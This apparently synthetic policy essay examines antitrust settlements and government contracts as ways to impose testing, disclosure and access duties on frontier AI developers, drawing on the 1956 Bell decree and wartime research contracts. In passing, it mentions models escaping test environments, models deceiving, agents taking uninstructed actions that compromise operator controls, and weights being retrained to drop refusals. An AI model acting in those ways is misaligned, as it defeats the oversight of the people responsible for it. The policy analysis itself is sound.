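# Antitrust settlements and government contracts as ways to impose safety obligations on AI developers

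## The two tools, and what AI developers are already bound to do

Antitrust settlements and government contracts both let a government impose detailed duties on a particular company without passing a new law. In an antitrust settlement, a company that officials accuse of harming competition accepts terms to end the case, and those terms become a binding order. In a government contract, a company accepts terms because it wants the sale. American technology policy has long used both. Examples include the military research contracts of the Second World War and the Cold War, and the 1956 decree that made the Bell telephone system license its patents.

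Interest in both tools has revived because of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Congress has passed no general law on the safety of those models. People who want safety rules can instead seek them through settlements, if these companies face antitrust cases, or through government contracts.

### How an antitrust settlement binds a company

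Two federal agencies, the Antitrust Division of the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), enforce antitrust law. A case begins with an investigation, in which officials can compel documents, written answers and testimony. If they conclude that the company has broken the law, they can file a complaint.

The Antitrust Division has settled most of its civil cases by consent decree, a court order whose terms the government and the defendant negotiate. *Explaining consent decree* (Rijo, 2026) cites a history by Douglas Ginsburg and Joshua Wright in which 87 percent of the Division's civil cases ended this way by the 1950s, and 97 percent by the 1980s. The company usually admits no wrongdoing, but the order binds it like any other judgment.

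The parties often negotiate a settlement before the lawsuit is filed. In February 2019 the United States sued Musical.ly, the app that became TikTok, and filed a 17-page agreed order with the complaint. The case concerned children's privacy, but the order contains the usual terms. The company had to obey the children's privacy law in future, delete data from the accounts of children under 13 and pay $5.7 million. It also had to keep compliance records for ten years and let officials demand sworn reports and interview its staff. Without the terms on records, reports and interviews, nobody outside the company could have known whether it was following the others. A safety settlement would need similar terms.

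A judge must review a Justice Department antitrust settlement under the Tunney Act of 1974. The department must publish the proposed decree at least 60 days before it takes effect, explain its likely effect on competition and answer public comments. The company must disclose its contacts with officials about it. The judge then decides, under a deferential test, whether the decree is in the public interest. The FTC can settle without a judge. It accepts a consent order provisionally, takes comments for 30 days and then votes on a final version, which may run for 20 years.

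The penalty for breaching an order depends on who issued it. A company that disobeys a court's decree is in contempt, and the judge can fine it until it complies. A company that breaches a final FTC order owes up to $53,088 per violation, and each day of a continuing breach counts as a separate violation. Neglecting one duty for a year could therefore cost up to about $19 million, which a company with billions in revenue can absorb. Penalties grow with the number of violations. In 2012, for example, Google paid $22.5 million for breaching an FTC privacy order that was less than a year old.

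An antitrust decree appeals to people who want safety rules because a court or an agency can enforce it, it can outlast several administrations, and it applies even to a company that sells nothing to the government. But officials must first have a credible claim that the company broke competition law, and careless testing of a dangerous model is not in itself an antitrust violation. A decree also binds only the company that signed it, not its rivals.

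### How a government contract binds a company

The government can set safety conditions through procurement, its buying, without accusing a company of anything. An agency publishes a solicitation, which describes what it wants to buy, which clauses the contract will contain and how it will compare offers. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, says a safety condition can enter the solicitation as a floor or a discriminator. For example, an agency that wants suppliers to submit their models for government testing can make testing a floor, so that a developer that refuses cannot win, or a discriminator, so that testing only improves the developer's score. Tillipman thinks the discriminator is often stronger at first, because companies adjust to it before anyone has announced a mandate.

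When the agency awards the contract, its clauses become enforceable promises. These can be strict, as in the Energy Department's 2026 clause on "unbiased AI principles", which carries out a presidential order against "woke AI". The department treats compliance as "material" to both award and payment, and warns that it may terminate the contract of a company that fails to comply. The clause also has a flow-down, which requires the main contractor to put the same term into subcontracts at every tier. A model developer may therefore be bound by the government's conditions through a customer, without signing a federal contract itself.

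During performance the company delivers the product, certifies that it has met the terms and sends invoices. If it has broken a term, the agency can withhold payment or terminate the contract. The government can also exclude the company from future work, either by debarring it, which closes off new federal contracts for a period of years, or by designating it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets an agency shut out a supplier on national security grounds. If the company knowingly certified something false, the government can recover three times its loss under the False Claims Act, plus a penalty for each false claim. A private whistleblower can start the suit and keep a share of the proceeds. The word "material" in the Energy Department's letter matters because a false statement creates liability only if it was material to payment.

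Contracting is a quick route, and the government already uses it. Officials can act through policy memoranda and class deviations (approved departures from the acquisition rules for a whole class of contracts) well before any formal rulemaking ends. In May 2026, *US relationship with frontier AI developers takes the spotlight* (Whitford 2026) described federal contracts as the Trump administration's current means of influencing frontier developers. Tillipman would prefer public standards but expects the pressure to work, because contractors seldom walk away from the government and instead fight over the terms.

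She objects that outsiders see this kind of rule-making only in fragments, spread over thousands of solicitations and clauses. Advocates of safety terms face another difficulty, because the buyer chooses the conditions and can just as easily write a contract that requires fewer safeguards.

### Safety, disclosure and access

The duties that either tool might carry fall under three names.

- **A safety obligation** is a duty to test or secure a model. OpenAI, for example, might have to find out before release whether a new model can break into a well-defended company network without human help.
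- **A disclosure obligation** is a duty to report facts about a model. Anthropic might have to tell a named agency within 72 hours that a model under test had reached a computer outside its test environment.
- **An access obligation** is a duty to let outsiders use or examine models, data or inventions. Google might have to give an outside laboratory a month with an unreleased Gemini model. Bell's duty to license its patents belongs here too.

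A workable term often requires the developer to run a test, report the result and let someone else repeat it. The usual wording of safety promises needs some redrafting to do this. For example, a company could satisfy "The developer will test its models for dangerous capabilities" by running one easy test a week after release and keeping the results private.

That matters because of the law on contempt. In *United States v. Armour* (1971), Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that judges must find the scope of a consent decree within its "four corners", meaning in its text and not in what the government had hoped to achieve. Under *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019), a judge should not hold a party in civil contempt where there is a "fair ground of doubt" that the order forbade its conduct, and a vague promise nearly always leaves such doubt. The table shows one way to close the gaps, with illustrative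 figures.

| Question | A checkable answer |
|---|---|
| Who acts? | The developer runs the tests. An outside assessor, named in the order, repeats a sample that the assessor picks. |
| What do they test? | Whether the model can find and exploit unknown software flaws, using the tasks and pass marks in an annex, on a version that does not refuse requests. |
| By when? | The assessor has the results 30 days before anyone outside the testing team uses the model, whether inside the company or beyond it. |
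| What proves it? | A report that a named executive signs, with complete test logs, which the developer keeps for five years. |
| What follows a breach? | The developer may not use or release the model until the assessor has the results, and pays a fixed sum for each day it does so anyway. In a contract, the agency may also stop payment and terminate. |

The version without refusals is included because, when a model refuses to write an attack during a test, the assessor learns little about what it could do for a user who had bypassed its safeguards. Under the voluntary scheme in the June 2026 executive order on frontier models, the government may ask for at most thirty days of early access, so developers have already planned around that limit.

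The deadline runs from first use inside the company because some of the trouble in 2026 came before release. According to the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. A test required only before public release would come too late to prevent that. Even the term in the table would not catch a model that escaped during the test itself. That calls for a separate duty to monitor.

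The annex is the weak spot because models improve so fast that a list of tests from 2026 may be useless by 2028, while an FTC order can run until the 2040s. Somebody must have the power to revise the list, and that person or body will have much of the authority under the term.

### What the law already requires

A new obligation is worth bargaining for only if it requires something developers don't already have to do. In the United States, most existing obligations come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its most demanding requirements apply to large frontier developers, those that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and earn more than $500 million a year.

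Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the main duties. Developers must publish a safety framework and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk, report critical safety incidents and respect whistleblower protections. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53*, the incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, along with confidential summaries of the risks from models that a company uses only internally. The public cannot obtain the reports or the summaries through a records request.

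SB 53 prescribes no tests. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* compares it with a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The vetoed bill had strict liability and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while SB 53 gives developers 15 days and leaves them to explain in their own frameworks how they assess and reduce risk. The state can penalize a large developer for breaking its framework, but the developer wrote the framework and may amend it. BillTrack50 puts the penalty at up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

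There is a respectable case for this approach. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about a fast-moving technology before the state commits itself to rules that may prove wrong. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's study for the American Enterprise Institute, makes a similar case and calls mandated transparency the right starting point. If they are right, a settlement or contract could add most by requiring verification, since the state still depends heavily on what developers choose to measure. *Trust but Verify* also calls for California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

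SB 53 also defines a critical safety incident narrowly, which would leave out many alarming events. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and deception by a model counts only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026), a set of ten federal recommendations from NIST, NSA and CISA, has a wider definition, under which an incident occurs when AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's controls. One recommendation is to notify the government, but all ten are voluntary. A contract clause that adopted the wider definition and made notification compulsory would be a real improvement.

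California has shown that a state can take an AI developer to court. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August 2026 into an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. He then subpoenaed OpenAI, as the California Department of Justice announced on 30 September in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), and filed the lawsuit on 15 November. Such a suit can end in a negotiated judgment that sets terms for the developer, as a federal antitrust case can.

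New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws of their own. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so in late 2026 developers are preparing for it but are not yet bound by it.

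The European Union requires more. Under its AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU have had to document them and publish a summary of their training data since August 2025. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, pose "systemic risk". Their developers must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to impose fines from August 2026, up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may also demand access to a model to evaluate it. No American statute gives a federal agency a comparable general power over frontier models, so access is where an American settlement or contract could add the most.

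The state laws may not last. A budget bill included a moratorium on state AI regulation until the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and in November 2026 Ziosi was still treating SB 53 as a law for California to implement. Even so, the threat means that a federal decree that only repeated SB 53's duties could be worth negotiating. It would add little today, but it would survive a court ruling or an act of Congress that invalidated SB 53.

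### Voluntary testing at the Commerce Department

American developers already give the government access to their models under agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. CAISI began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute and signed its first agreements under that name in 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and announced that it had renegotiated the earlier ones to fit the administration's AI policy.

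NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the most detail on how this works. CAISI's staff evaluate models before and after release, and by May they had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers frequently hand over versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. This gives CAISI deep access, but the announcement refers to "voluntary product improvements" and mentions no power to delay a release or penalty for a developer that stops cooperating.

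The public also can't count on learning the results. In June 2026, a week after the executive order on frontier models, the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the Journal's account that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was among those officials and that CAISI would keep testing internally. By the end of the month, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, had written to the White House asking it to let CAISI publish. His office reproduced the letter in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

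The center has kept issuing guidance despite the pause, and on 17 July it published NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which judged the Chinese model probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) at its release. But in November the Associated Press, in a story carried as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), still described the center as having stopped publishing its research. The center had no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the news agency that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. The center also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which includes the president's preferred term for AI.

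The administration's other voluntary arrangements are no easier to inspect. Officials finalized a framework for testing frontier models in August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that they still had not released it a month later. In September, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a safety pact but did not explain how anyone would monitor it.

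These agreements give anyone drafting a new term a baseline and an experienced testing center to use. An order requiring pre-release testing could send models to that center, though its $10 million a year would hardly cover much more work. CAISI already has one link to procurement through a memorandum it signed in March 2026 with the General Services Administration, the government's central buying agency. Under it, CAISI supports the evaluation of models on USAi, the platform through which federal agencies try out and adopt AI.

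## What the 1956 Bell decree required and what followed

People who want antitrust settlements to change how technology companies share their work usually start with the 1956 Bell decree, because economists have measured its effects. The Bell System consisted of American Telephone & Telegraph (AT&T), the operating companies it controlled, the manufacturer Western Electric and a research arm, Bell Laboratories. It owned or controlled 98 percent of the country's long-distance telephone facilities and 85 percent of the local ones. The operating companies bought all their equipment from Western Electric, which therefore had more than 90 percent of the market.

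On 14 January 1949 the United States sued AT&T and Western Electric under the Sherman Act, the 1890 law against monopolies. According to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017), the government alleged that the two companies had shut rivals out of the market for telephone equipment by using exclusive supply contracts and by refusing to license Bell's patents, or licensing them only on conditions that kept Bell in control.

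The government asked the court to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing companies. AT&T would have had to buy its equipment by competitive bidding, and Bell to license all its patents at reasonable royalties.

The case was settled before trial. Judge Thomas Meaney signed the agreed judgment on 24 January 1956 without hearing testimony or deciding any disputed fact. AT&T kept Western Electric intact after the Defense Department, which relied on Bell's research, lobbied against a break-up. But the government got more than it had asked for on patents, because Bell had to license its existing ones royalty-free.

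### What the judgment ordered

The decree's terms are easiest to follow in *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc* (1981), in which Judge Vincent Biunno of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey went through them section by section.

Sections X and XI covered patents and required Bell to grant non-exclusive licenses under "any, some, or all" of its patents, in Biunno's summary, including future ones. Patents issued before the judgment were royalty-free to any applicant except General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, which already exchanged licenses with Bell under a 1932 agreement. Bell could charge a reasonable royalty for later patents, and the court would set the rate if the parties could not agree. Patents then lasted 17 years from issue, so the last royalty-free ones expired in January 1973, but Bell still had to license its later patents. Around 1980, a company that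 wanted Bell's patents on modems, which send computer data over telephone lines, asked the court to set its terms.

A patent seldom contains everything a manufacturer needs to know. Section XIV therefore required Bell to give its licensees technical information, such as manufacturing drawings, material specifications and the tests that a finished part had to pass. Bell could charge a reasonable fee and ask for similar information in return. Only licensees based in the United States and free of foreign control qualified, and any federal agency could restrict the information for national security reasons.

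Sections IV and V limited AT&T to common carrier communications, which the judgment defined as services "the charges for which are subject to public regulation", and barred Western Electric from making "any equipment which is of a type not sold or leased" to Bell companies for use in providing those services. Both companies could still work for the government. Western Electric, for example, could take on "any business engaged in for the plaintiff or any agency thereof", and the plaintiff was the United States. Other exceptions included directory advertising and the artificial larynx. The trade magazine Broadcasting reported that Bell would also have to sell Westrex, a subsidiary that supplied sound equipment to film studios and had sales of $16 million in 1955.

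To allow compliance to be checked, the decree required Western Electric to keep accounts showing what its equipment cost to make, and it let the Justice Department inspect books, interview employees and demand written reports. Either side could ask the court "at any time" to interpret, change or enforce the judgment. The government also reserved the right to seek three listed kinds of further order without showing that circumstances had changed. One of these would have required Western Electric to sell telephone equipment to independent telephone companies.

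The decree's limits on Bell's business became hard to apply once computers and telephones began to merge. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) told AT&T to sell handsets and computer-based services through a separate subsidiary, and relied partly on competition to keep prices fair. The Justice Department argued that obeying this order would breach the decree, because the prices would no longer be regulated in the old way. AT&T asked the court to resolve the conflict.

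Biunno ruled in 1981 that the decree did not prevent this, because the FCC still had authority over the charges. He read the judgment within its four corners, as *Armour* requires. He also noted that if the judgment had allowed only the products of 1956, Western Electric could not have made electronic exchanges or optical fiber. Drafters who wanted that limit could easily have added the word "now". A general category can cover new technology that a fixed list would miss, but someone else may change its meaning.

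### New inventions, mostly from newcomers

The free licenses covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3 percent of all unexpired US patents. To find out whether the licenses led to new inventions, Watzinger and colleagues counted how often later patents cited Bell's. An inventor who builds on an earlier patent has to cite it even if the license is free. The measure is noisy because patent examiners add some citations themselves.

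A raw count would mislead, since other inventors cited Bell's patents more often than average and citations fall off as a patent ages. The economists therefore compared each Bell patent with other companies' patents from the same year and the same technology class that had drawn the same number of citations up to 1949. They used only Bell patents from before 1949, so that the lawsuit could not have influenced what Bell chose to patent. There were 4,731 of these, and 4,533 had at least one match, which gave 70,180 patents for comparison. The estimate is a difference between two differences:

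effect = (Bell patents after − Bell patents before) − (matched patents after − matched patents before)

Each term is the average number of citations per patent per year from other companies. "Before" means 1949 to 1954, and "after" means 1955 to 1960. Without the decree, a Bell patent would have received about 0.115 citations a year in the later period. It received 0.020 more, an increase of 17 percent. That adds up to about 940 extra citations over six years if the effect was the same for all 7,820 patents.

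The 17 percent figure comes from the working paper. The published article, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, kept the main conclusion that innovation rose lastingly, but only outside telecommunications. Three of the same economists later checked the size of the effect in Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021), *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*. They re-ran the published design without Bell's transistor patents, and their estimates again come to about 17 percent. The American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021) puts the value of the additional patents at up to $5.8 billion. This is an upper limit because the calculation assumes that nobody would have made the citing inventions without the decree.

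Two checks support the comparison. Citations to Bell's patents and to the matched patents moved together until 1954. General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse got nothing new from the decree, and neither did International Telephone and Telegraph, which already pooled patents with Bell. Those four companies made 12 percent of all citations to Bell's patents, and their citations did not rise. A general boom in electronics should have raised them too.

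The increase in the working paper begins in 1955, a year before the judgment, but Bell had already offered to license its patents in 1954, and the *New York Times* reported settlement talks in May 1955. Bell apparently used its knowledge of the coming settlement. Patents issued before the judgment would be free while later ones could earn royalties, and from the first half of 1955 Bell's pending applications began to take longer than other companies' to become patents. Companies can be expected to plan around a cut-off date in a settlement.

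Small newcomers gained most from the decree. Citations to Bell's patents from young, small companies and individual inventors rose by 32 percent, while those from everyone else rose by about 6 percent, too little to distinguish from zero. The newcomers made only a third of all citations to Bell's patents but accounted for about 70 percent of the increase. Before the decree, Bell had charged royalties of 1 to 6 percent of the sales price, with lower rates for companies that could offer their own patents in exchange, which new companies did not have.

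Gordon Moore, who co-founded Intel, credited the 1949 lawsuit with allowing an independent semiconductor industry to get started. He also pointed to scientists such as William Shockley, who left Bell to start companies. To test whether these departures, rather than the licenses, explained the increase in citations, Watzinger and colleagues separated out former Bell inventors and the people who had worked with them. Citations from that group fell, and the entire increase came from inventors with no connection to Bell.

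They also claim, more broadly, that the decree permanently raised the amount of invention in the United States. Between 1955 and 1960, patent applications rose by about 25 percent in narrow technology fields where Bell had a licensed patent, compared with similar fields where it had none. This is weaker evidence than the citations. The gap started to widen in 1953, before anyone could have known the terms, and Bell's fields were already much busier than the others. Some of them may have been fields where electronics was taking off anyway.

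### Why nothing changed in telephone equipment

About 42 percent of the licensed patents were mainly for telephone equipment, the market at issue in the lawsuit. Watzinger and colleagues found no increase in follow-on invention there. Follow-on invention increased more in technologies further from telephones.

They attribute this to Bell's control of the customers. A rival could now use Bell's designs for free but had almost nobody to sell to, because the operating companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. One witness told Congress that permission to manufacture was useless without a market. Stanley Barnes, who ran the Antitrust Division when it settled the case, had said in 1954 that licensing at reasonable rates was "only good window dressing" for the telephone business. He later defended the settlement by arguing that confining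 Bell to a regulated business was enough to prevent excessive prices.

The economists rejected the possibility that telephone technology had run out of promising ideas, because Bell's own patenting in the field did not slow. Their explanation still depends on the assumption that free licenses would otherwise have helped every industry about equally, which nobody can test directly.

The government sued AT&T again in 1974 on similar grounds, and this time the settlement broke up the Bell System in 1984. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) found that American patenting related to telecommunications then rose by 19 percent, driven by companies unrelated to Bell. Bell's successor companies patented less but produced as many top inventions as before.

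A break-up is still not the obvious remedy. In ProMarket's *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T* (2023), the same two economists warn that breaking up a company can be enormously costly and is worth doing only if no less costly remedy would work. Part of the telephone market opened without a break-up. In 1968 the FCC began to allow customers to attach other companies' devices to the network, and by 1981 it had found intense competition in telephones and other terminals. The connection rule got around the obstacle that free patents had left in place.

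### The transistor licenses of 1952

Bell's most famous act of sharing technology came four years before the decree. In 1947 its scientists had invented the transistor, the small switch and amplifier on which modern electronics depends. In April 1952 more than 100 people from almost 40 companies attended a nine-day symposium on how to make one. Afterward, over 30 companies bought licenses, each paying a $25,000 advance on future royalties. Early licensees included Sony, then a struggling young company, which went on to sell over 1.5 million pocket radios.

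No court had ordered this. Historians generally see it as an attempt to look generous while the antitrust suit was pending. Bell's engineers also hoped to learn from what other companies did with the device.

Using the same matching method, Nagler and colleagues found that citations to 72 transistor patents rose by about 135 percent after 1952 relative to matched patents, roughly eight times the effect of the 1956 decree on Bell's other patents. The licenses also spread the invention to other fields. Citations from outside a transistor patent's own technology class more than doubled, while the decree brought almost no such increase for Bell's other patents.

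The symposium seems to have helped those who attended. Citations from participating companies rose to several times the level of the comparison group, although these companies already planned to work on transistors. About two-thirds of the total increase came from inventors who had not attended. Many of them could learn from the proceedings, which Bell published as books that engineers nicknamed "Ma Bell's cookbook".

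Citations did not rise further when the decree eliminated the royalty in 1956. Nagler and colleagues conclude that access and instruction mattered more than price. The 1956 change was a limited test, since Bell had already lowered the rate from 5 percent to 2 percent in 1953. Even so, the result suggests that a company ordered to open its technology could charge a modest standard fee without defeating the order's purpose.

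The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The transistor had no real equal among the comparison patents, so the economists also compared citations to the transistor patents from inside telecommunications with those from outside, and only those from outside rose strongly. The economists cannot say, however, whether licensing produced inventions that would never otherwise have existed or only made inventions happen sooner.

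### Bell's own research

Bell continued to invent after the decree required it to give away its inventions. It built on its own patents slightly less after 1955, with about 0.006 fewer citations per patent each year, but the increase in citations from other companies was more than three times as large. Bell's total patenting was slightly lower than it would have been if the company had kept its earlier share of each field. The staff of Bell Laboratories kept growing, from 6,000 in 1950 to 12,000 in 1960 and 15,000 in 1965.

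Watzinger and colleagues attribute this mainly to how the government regulated Bell. Regulators let it earn a set rate of return, so it had little to gain by cutting research. The decree also let Bell charge royalties on later patents at about the old rates, so it still had some reward for new inventions.

The decree had a clearer effect on what Bell worked on. More than half of the licensed patents were outside telecommunications because of Bell's war work and commitment to basic science. After 1956 the company could not enter other industries, and the share of its patents related to communications rose. Bell still did important work in other areas, including the Unix operating system in 1969, but it could not enter the software business and licensed Unix cheaply to universities.

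### Evidence from other cases

IBM signed its own decree on 25 January 1956, the day after Bell's. It had to license its patents, sell machines it had previously only leased and supply parts to independent repair companies. The effect of the licenses alone is hard to isolate because IBM's business practices changed at the same time. Watzinger and colleagues examined the IBM decree mainly to check whether it had distorted their results for Bell. When they removed every citation from patents that also cited IBM or RCA, which signed a licensing decree in 1958, their estimate stayed the same. As with Bell, licensing did not end IBM's dominance. The Justice Department sued it again in 1969, over computers, and dropped the case in 1982.

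The closest comparison is the American seizure of German-owned patents during the First World War. Petra Moser and Alessandra Voena found in *Compulsory Licensing* (2012) that American invention rose by about 20 percent, close to the figure for Bell, in fields where the government let American companies license German chemical patents under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. With Joerg Baten and Nicola Bianchi, Moser later found that German invention had also increased, by about 28 percent, in fields where Americans had taken licenses. That is some evidence against the fear that compulsory licensing discourages the original inventors, though the German companies had lost only their American rights.

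Other studies show that the effect of removing patent protection depends heavily on the field. Alberto Galasso and Mark Schankerman found that citations rose by 50 percent after courts invalidated a patent, but they studied only patents that someone had considered worth litigating. Bhaven Sampat and Heidi Williams found that patents on human genes had no effect on later research. A court should therefore not assume that opening an AI developer's patents would bring the same 17 percent increase.

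Jonathan Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, doubts that the postwar policy of weakening patents, which included the compulsory licensing decrees, helped small companies overall. In *Innovators, Firms, and Markets* (2021), he argues that weak patent protection favors large, integrated companies. They can profit from an invention through their factories, sales networks and, after the war, government contracts, while a small inventor may have nothing to sell except the patent.

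The Bell study cannot settle this. It shows that small companies gained from using a giant's patents, while Barnett is mostly concerned with their ability to protect their own. Also, if many decrees made companies everywhere more cautious about research, the matched patents would have been affected along with Bell's, and the comparison would miss the harm. The best reply to Barnett is probably a 1977 study by the economist F. M. Scherer, which found that companies under compulsory licensing orders spent at least as much of their revenue on research as similar companies did. But Scherer also compared companies within the same legal climate.

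### What carries over to AI developers

The decree imposed no safety duties, such as testing products for danger or reporting accidents, so the research on it concerns only access to inventions. The duty to license spread the technology widely, which was good when the technology was the transistor. But if an AI model can help an amateur break into a hospital's network, spreading it to thousands of small companies may be what a safety term should prevent.

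Patents are public, so the decree mostly removed a legal barrier to using knowledge that people could already read. Much of what a frontier AI developer knows, including its training methods and data, is secret. A court would have to order the company to disclose it, and could not undo the disclosure if the order proved to be a mistake. Section XIV of the decree, on technical information, is a better precedent than the free patents because it limited who could receive the material and let federal agencies withhold some of it.

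The problem is most severe with model weights. Bell's licensees still had to build a factory and learn to make the product, whereas someone with a copy of a model's weights has the finished product and can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Computing power cannot be shared like a patent, because a chip that one company is using is not available to another. An order to share it would have to set prices and rules for who gets priority, as regulators do for telephone lines.

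The decree's failure in telephone equipment is a warning for anyone who wants access terms to increase competition among AI developers. Google trains Gemini, runs data centers, and distributes the model through its own search engine and phones. If a court opened only Google's research, companies in other industries might benefit while direct rivals still struggled to find computing power and customers. A duty to give inventions away might also hurt Google more than it hurt Bell, because regulators guaranteed Bell a return on its research and no regulator does so for Google.

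The way the government enforced the decree is easier to reuse, and a judge was still interpreting the terms 25 years later. The clause that reserved three kinds of further order would suit an AI settlement particularly well, since it could let officials seek new tests as models change without proving each time that circumstances had changed. But the government could inspect Bell's records only to check compliance with the decree, so officials could inspect test logs or unreleased models only if a settlement contained duties concerning them.

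## What wartime and Cold War contracts made companies do with their research

The Bell decree opened up research that a company had already done, whereas contracts let the government influence research while scientists were still deciding what to work on. That influence depended mostly on how much of the product the government bought, who paid for the research, and whether officials could check that the company kept its promises.

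### Buying research without dictating the method

Before 1940 the federal government paid outsiders for very little research except in agriculture. In June 1940 Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution of Washington, persuaded President Franklin Roosevelt to create a committee that would hire companies and universities to work on military problems. In 1941 it became part of the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which Bush also led. OSRD spent over $536 million, more than $9 billion in 2022 dollars, on radar, rockets, penicillin, early atomic research and dozens of other subjects.

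The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) required little in its contracts. As Gross and Sampat (2022) describe them in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, the contractor agreed to study a stated problem and deliver a final report by a certain date. Researchers chose their own methods. OSRD reimbursed their costs, including overhead, which was new at the time. Contracts often ran for only six months, with an informal understanding that OSRD would extend them if the work went well. Most contractors began work under a letter of intent, weeks or months before signing the contract.

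The contracts had few terms a contractor could breach, but a contractor whose work strayed from its goals could lose the next six months of funding. Military liaison officers also followed each project, so OSRD seldom had to rely on the final report to learn how the work was going.

### Who kept the patents

OSRD's first patent clause let the government alone decide whether to patent an invention and who would own it. Several companies refused to sign. They were lending their best staff at cost, often for work close to their own business, and had already spent years developing the know-how. Under the clause, a company might lose the right to use an invention by its own employees while the government licensed it to a competitor.

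After long negotiations, OSRD offered a different clause, known as the "long form." It gave the company the first right to patent an invention. The government received an irrevocable, royalty-free license to make and use the invention for national defense, after failing to get a license for all government purposes. The company had to report every invention before final settlement of the contract. If it chose not to seek a patent, the government could apply instead and give the company a free license.

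OSRD kept its original clause, the "short form", for work in which the government supplied much of the equipment, staff and training. This covered the large university laboratories, such as the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and medical research, where scientists generally disapproved of patents. Contracts on atomic fission began with the long form, and OSRD switched them to the short form once it was clear the work might produce a bomb.

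Companies usually kept their patents under contracts with the wartime agencies. Kreeger reports in *The Control of Patent Rights Resulting from Federal Research* that the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) took title to patents in about a third of its contracts, which carried two-thirds of its money, but in almost none of its contracts with industrial companies. The War Department took title in only 37 of about 11,500 research contracts, and the Navy apparently in none of about 2,350.

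The Army's Quartermaster Corps, however, got title to patents in about half of its development contracts during the roughly six months before April 1945 when it asked for title as a matter of policy. It backed down whenever a company raised "cogent objections". Its suppliers may have cared less about patents than radar manufacturers did. Even so, the War Department rarely got title partly because its officials rarely asked for it.

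Kreeger, who had edited a 1947 report in which the Attorney General recommended government ownership of patents, thought the usual practice of leaving them with contractors was harmful. He argued that a contractor that keeps the patents will prefer projects likely to yield them and will hide its progress from others in the field. The practice continued nonetheless. According to the U.S. Senate's *Patent Practices of the Department of Defense* (1961), the department was by then paying for about half of the $12 billion the country spent each year on research and development, and its policy had been to take only a free license.

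OSRD also influenced companies that it did not pay. Drug companies spent their own money learning to produce natural penicillin. OSRD's medical committee gave them evidence that the drug worked, passed technical information between them and negotiated waivers to protect their cooperation from antitrust cases. The companies agreed to let the committee organize the clinical testing. Hospitals received the drug free and had to send back detailed case reports, which eventually covered more than 10,000 patients. The cost of 100,000 units fell from $20 to less than $1.

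This is one of the closer wartime parallels to outside testing of an AI model, since the manufacturers neither chose who tried the product nor collected the results. They had unusual reasons to accept this. The drug was scarce, the country was at war, and the molecule was already known, so they had no strong patent to protect.

### What the wartime spending left behind

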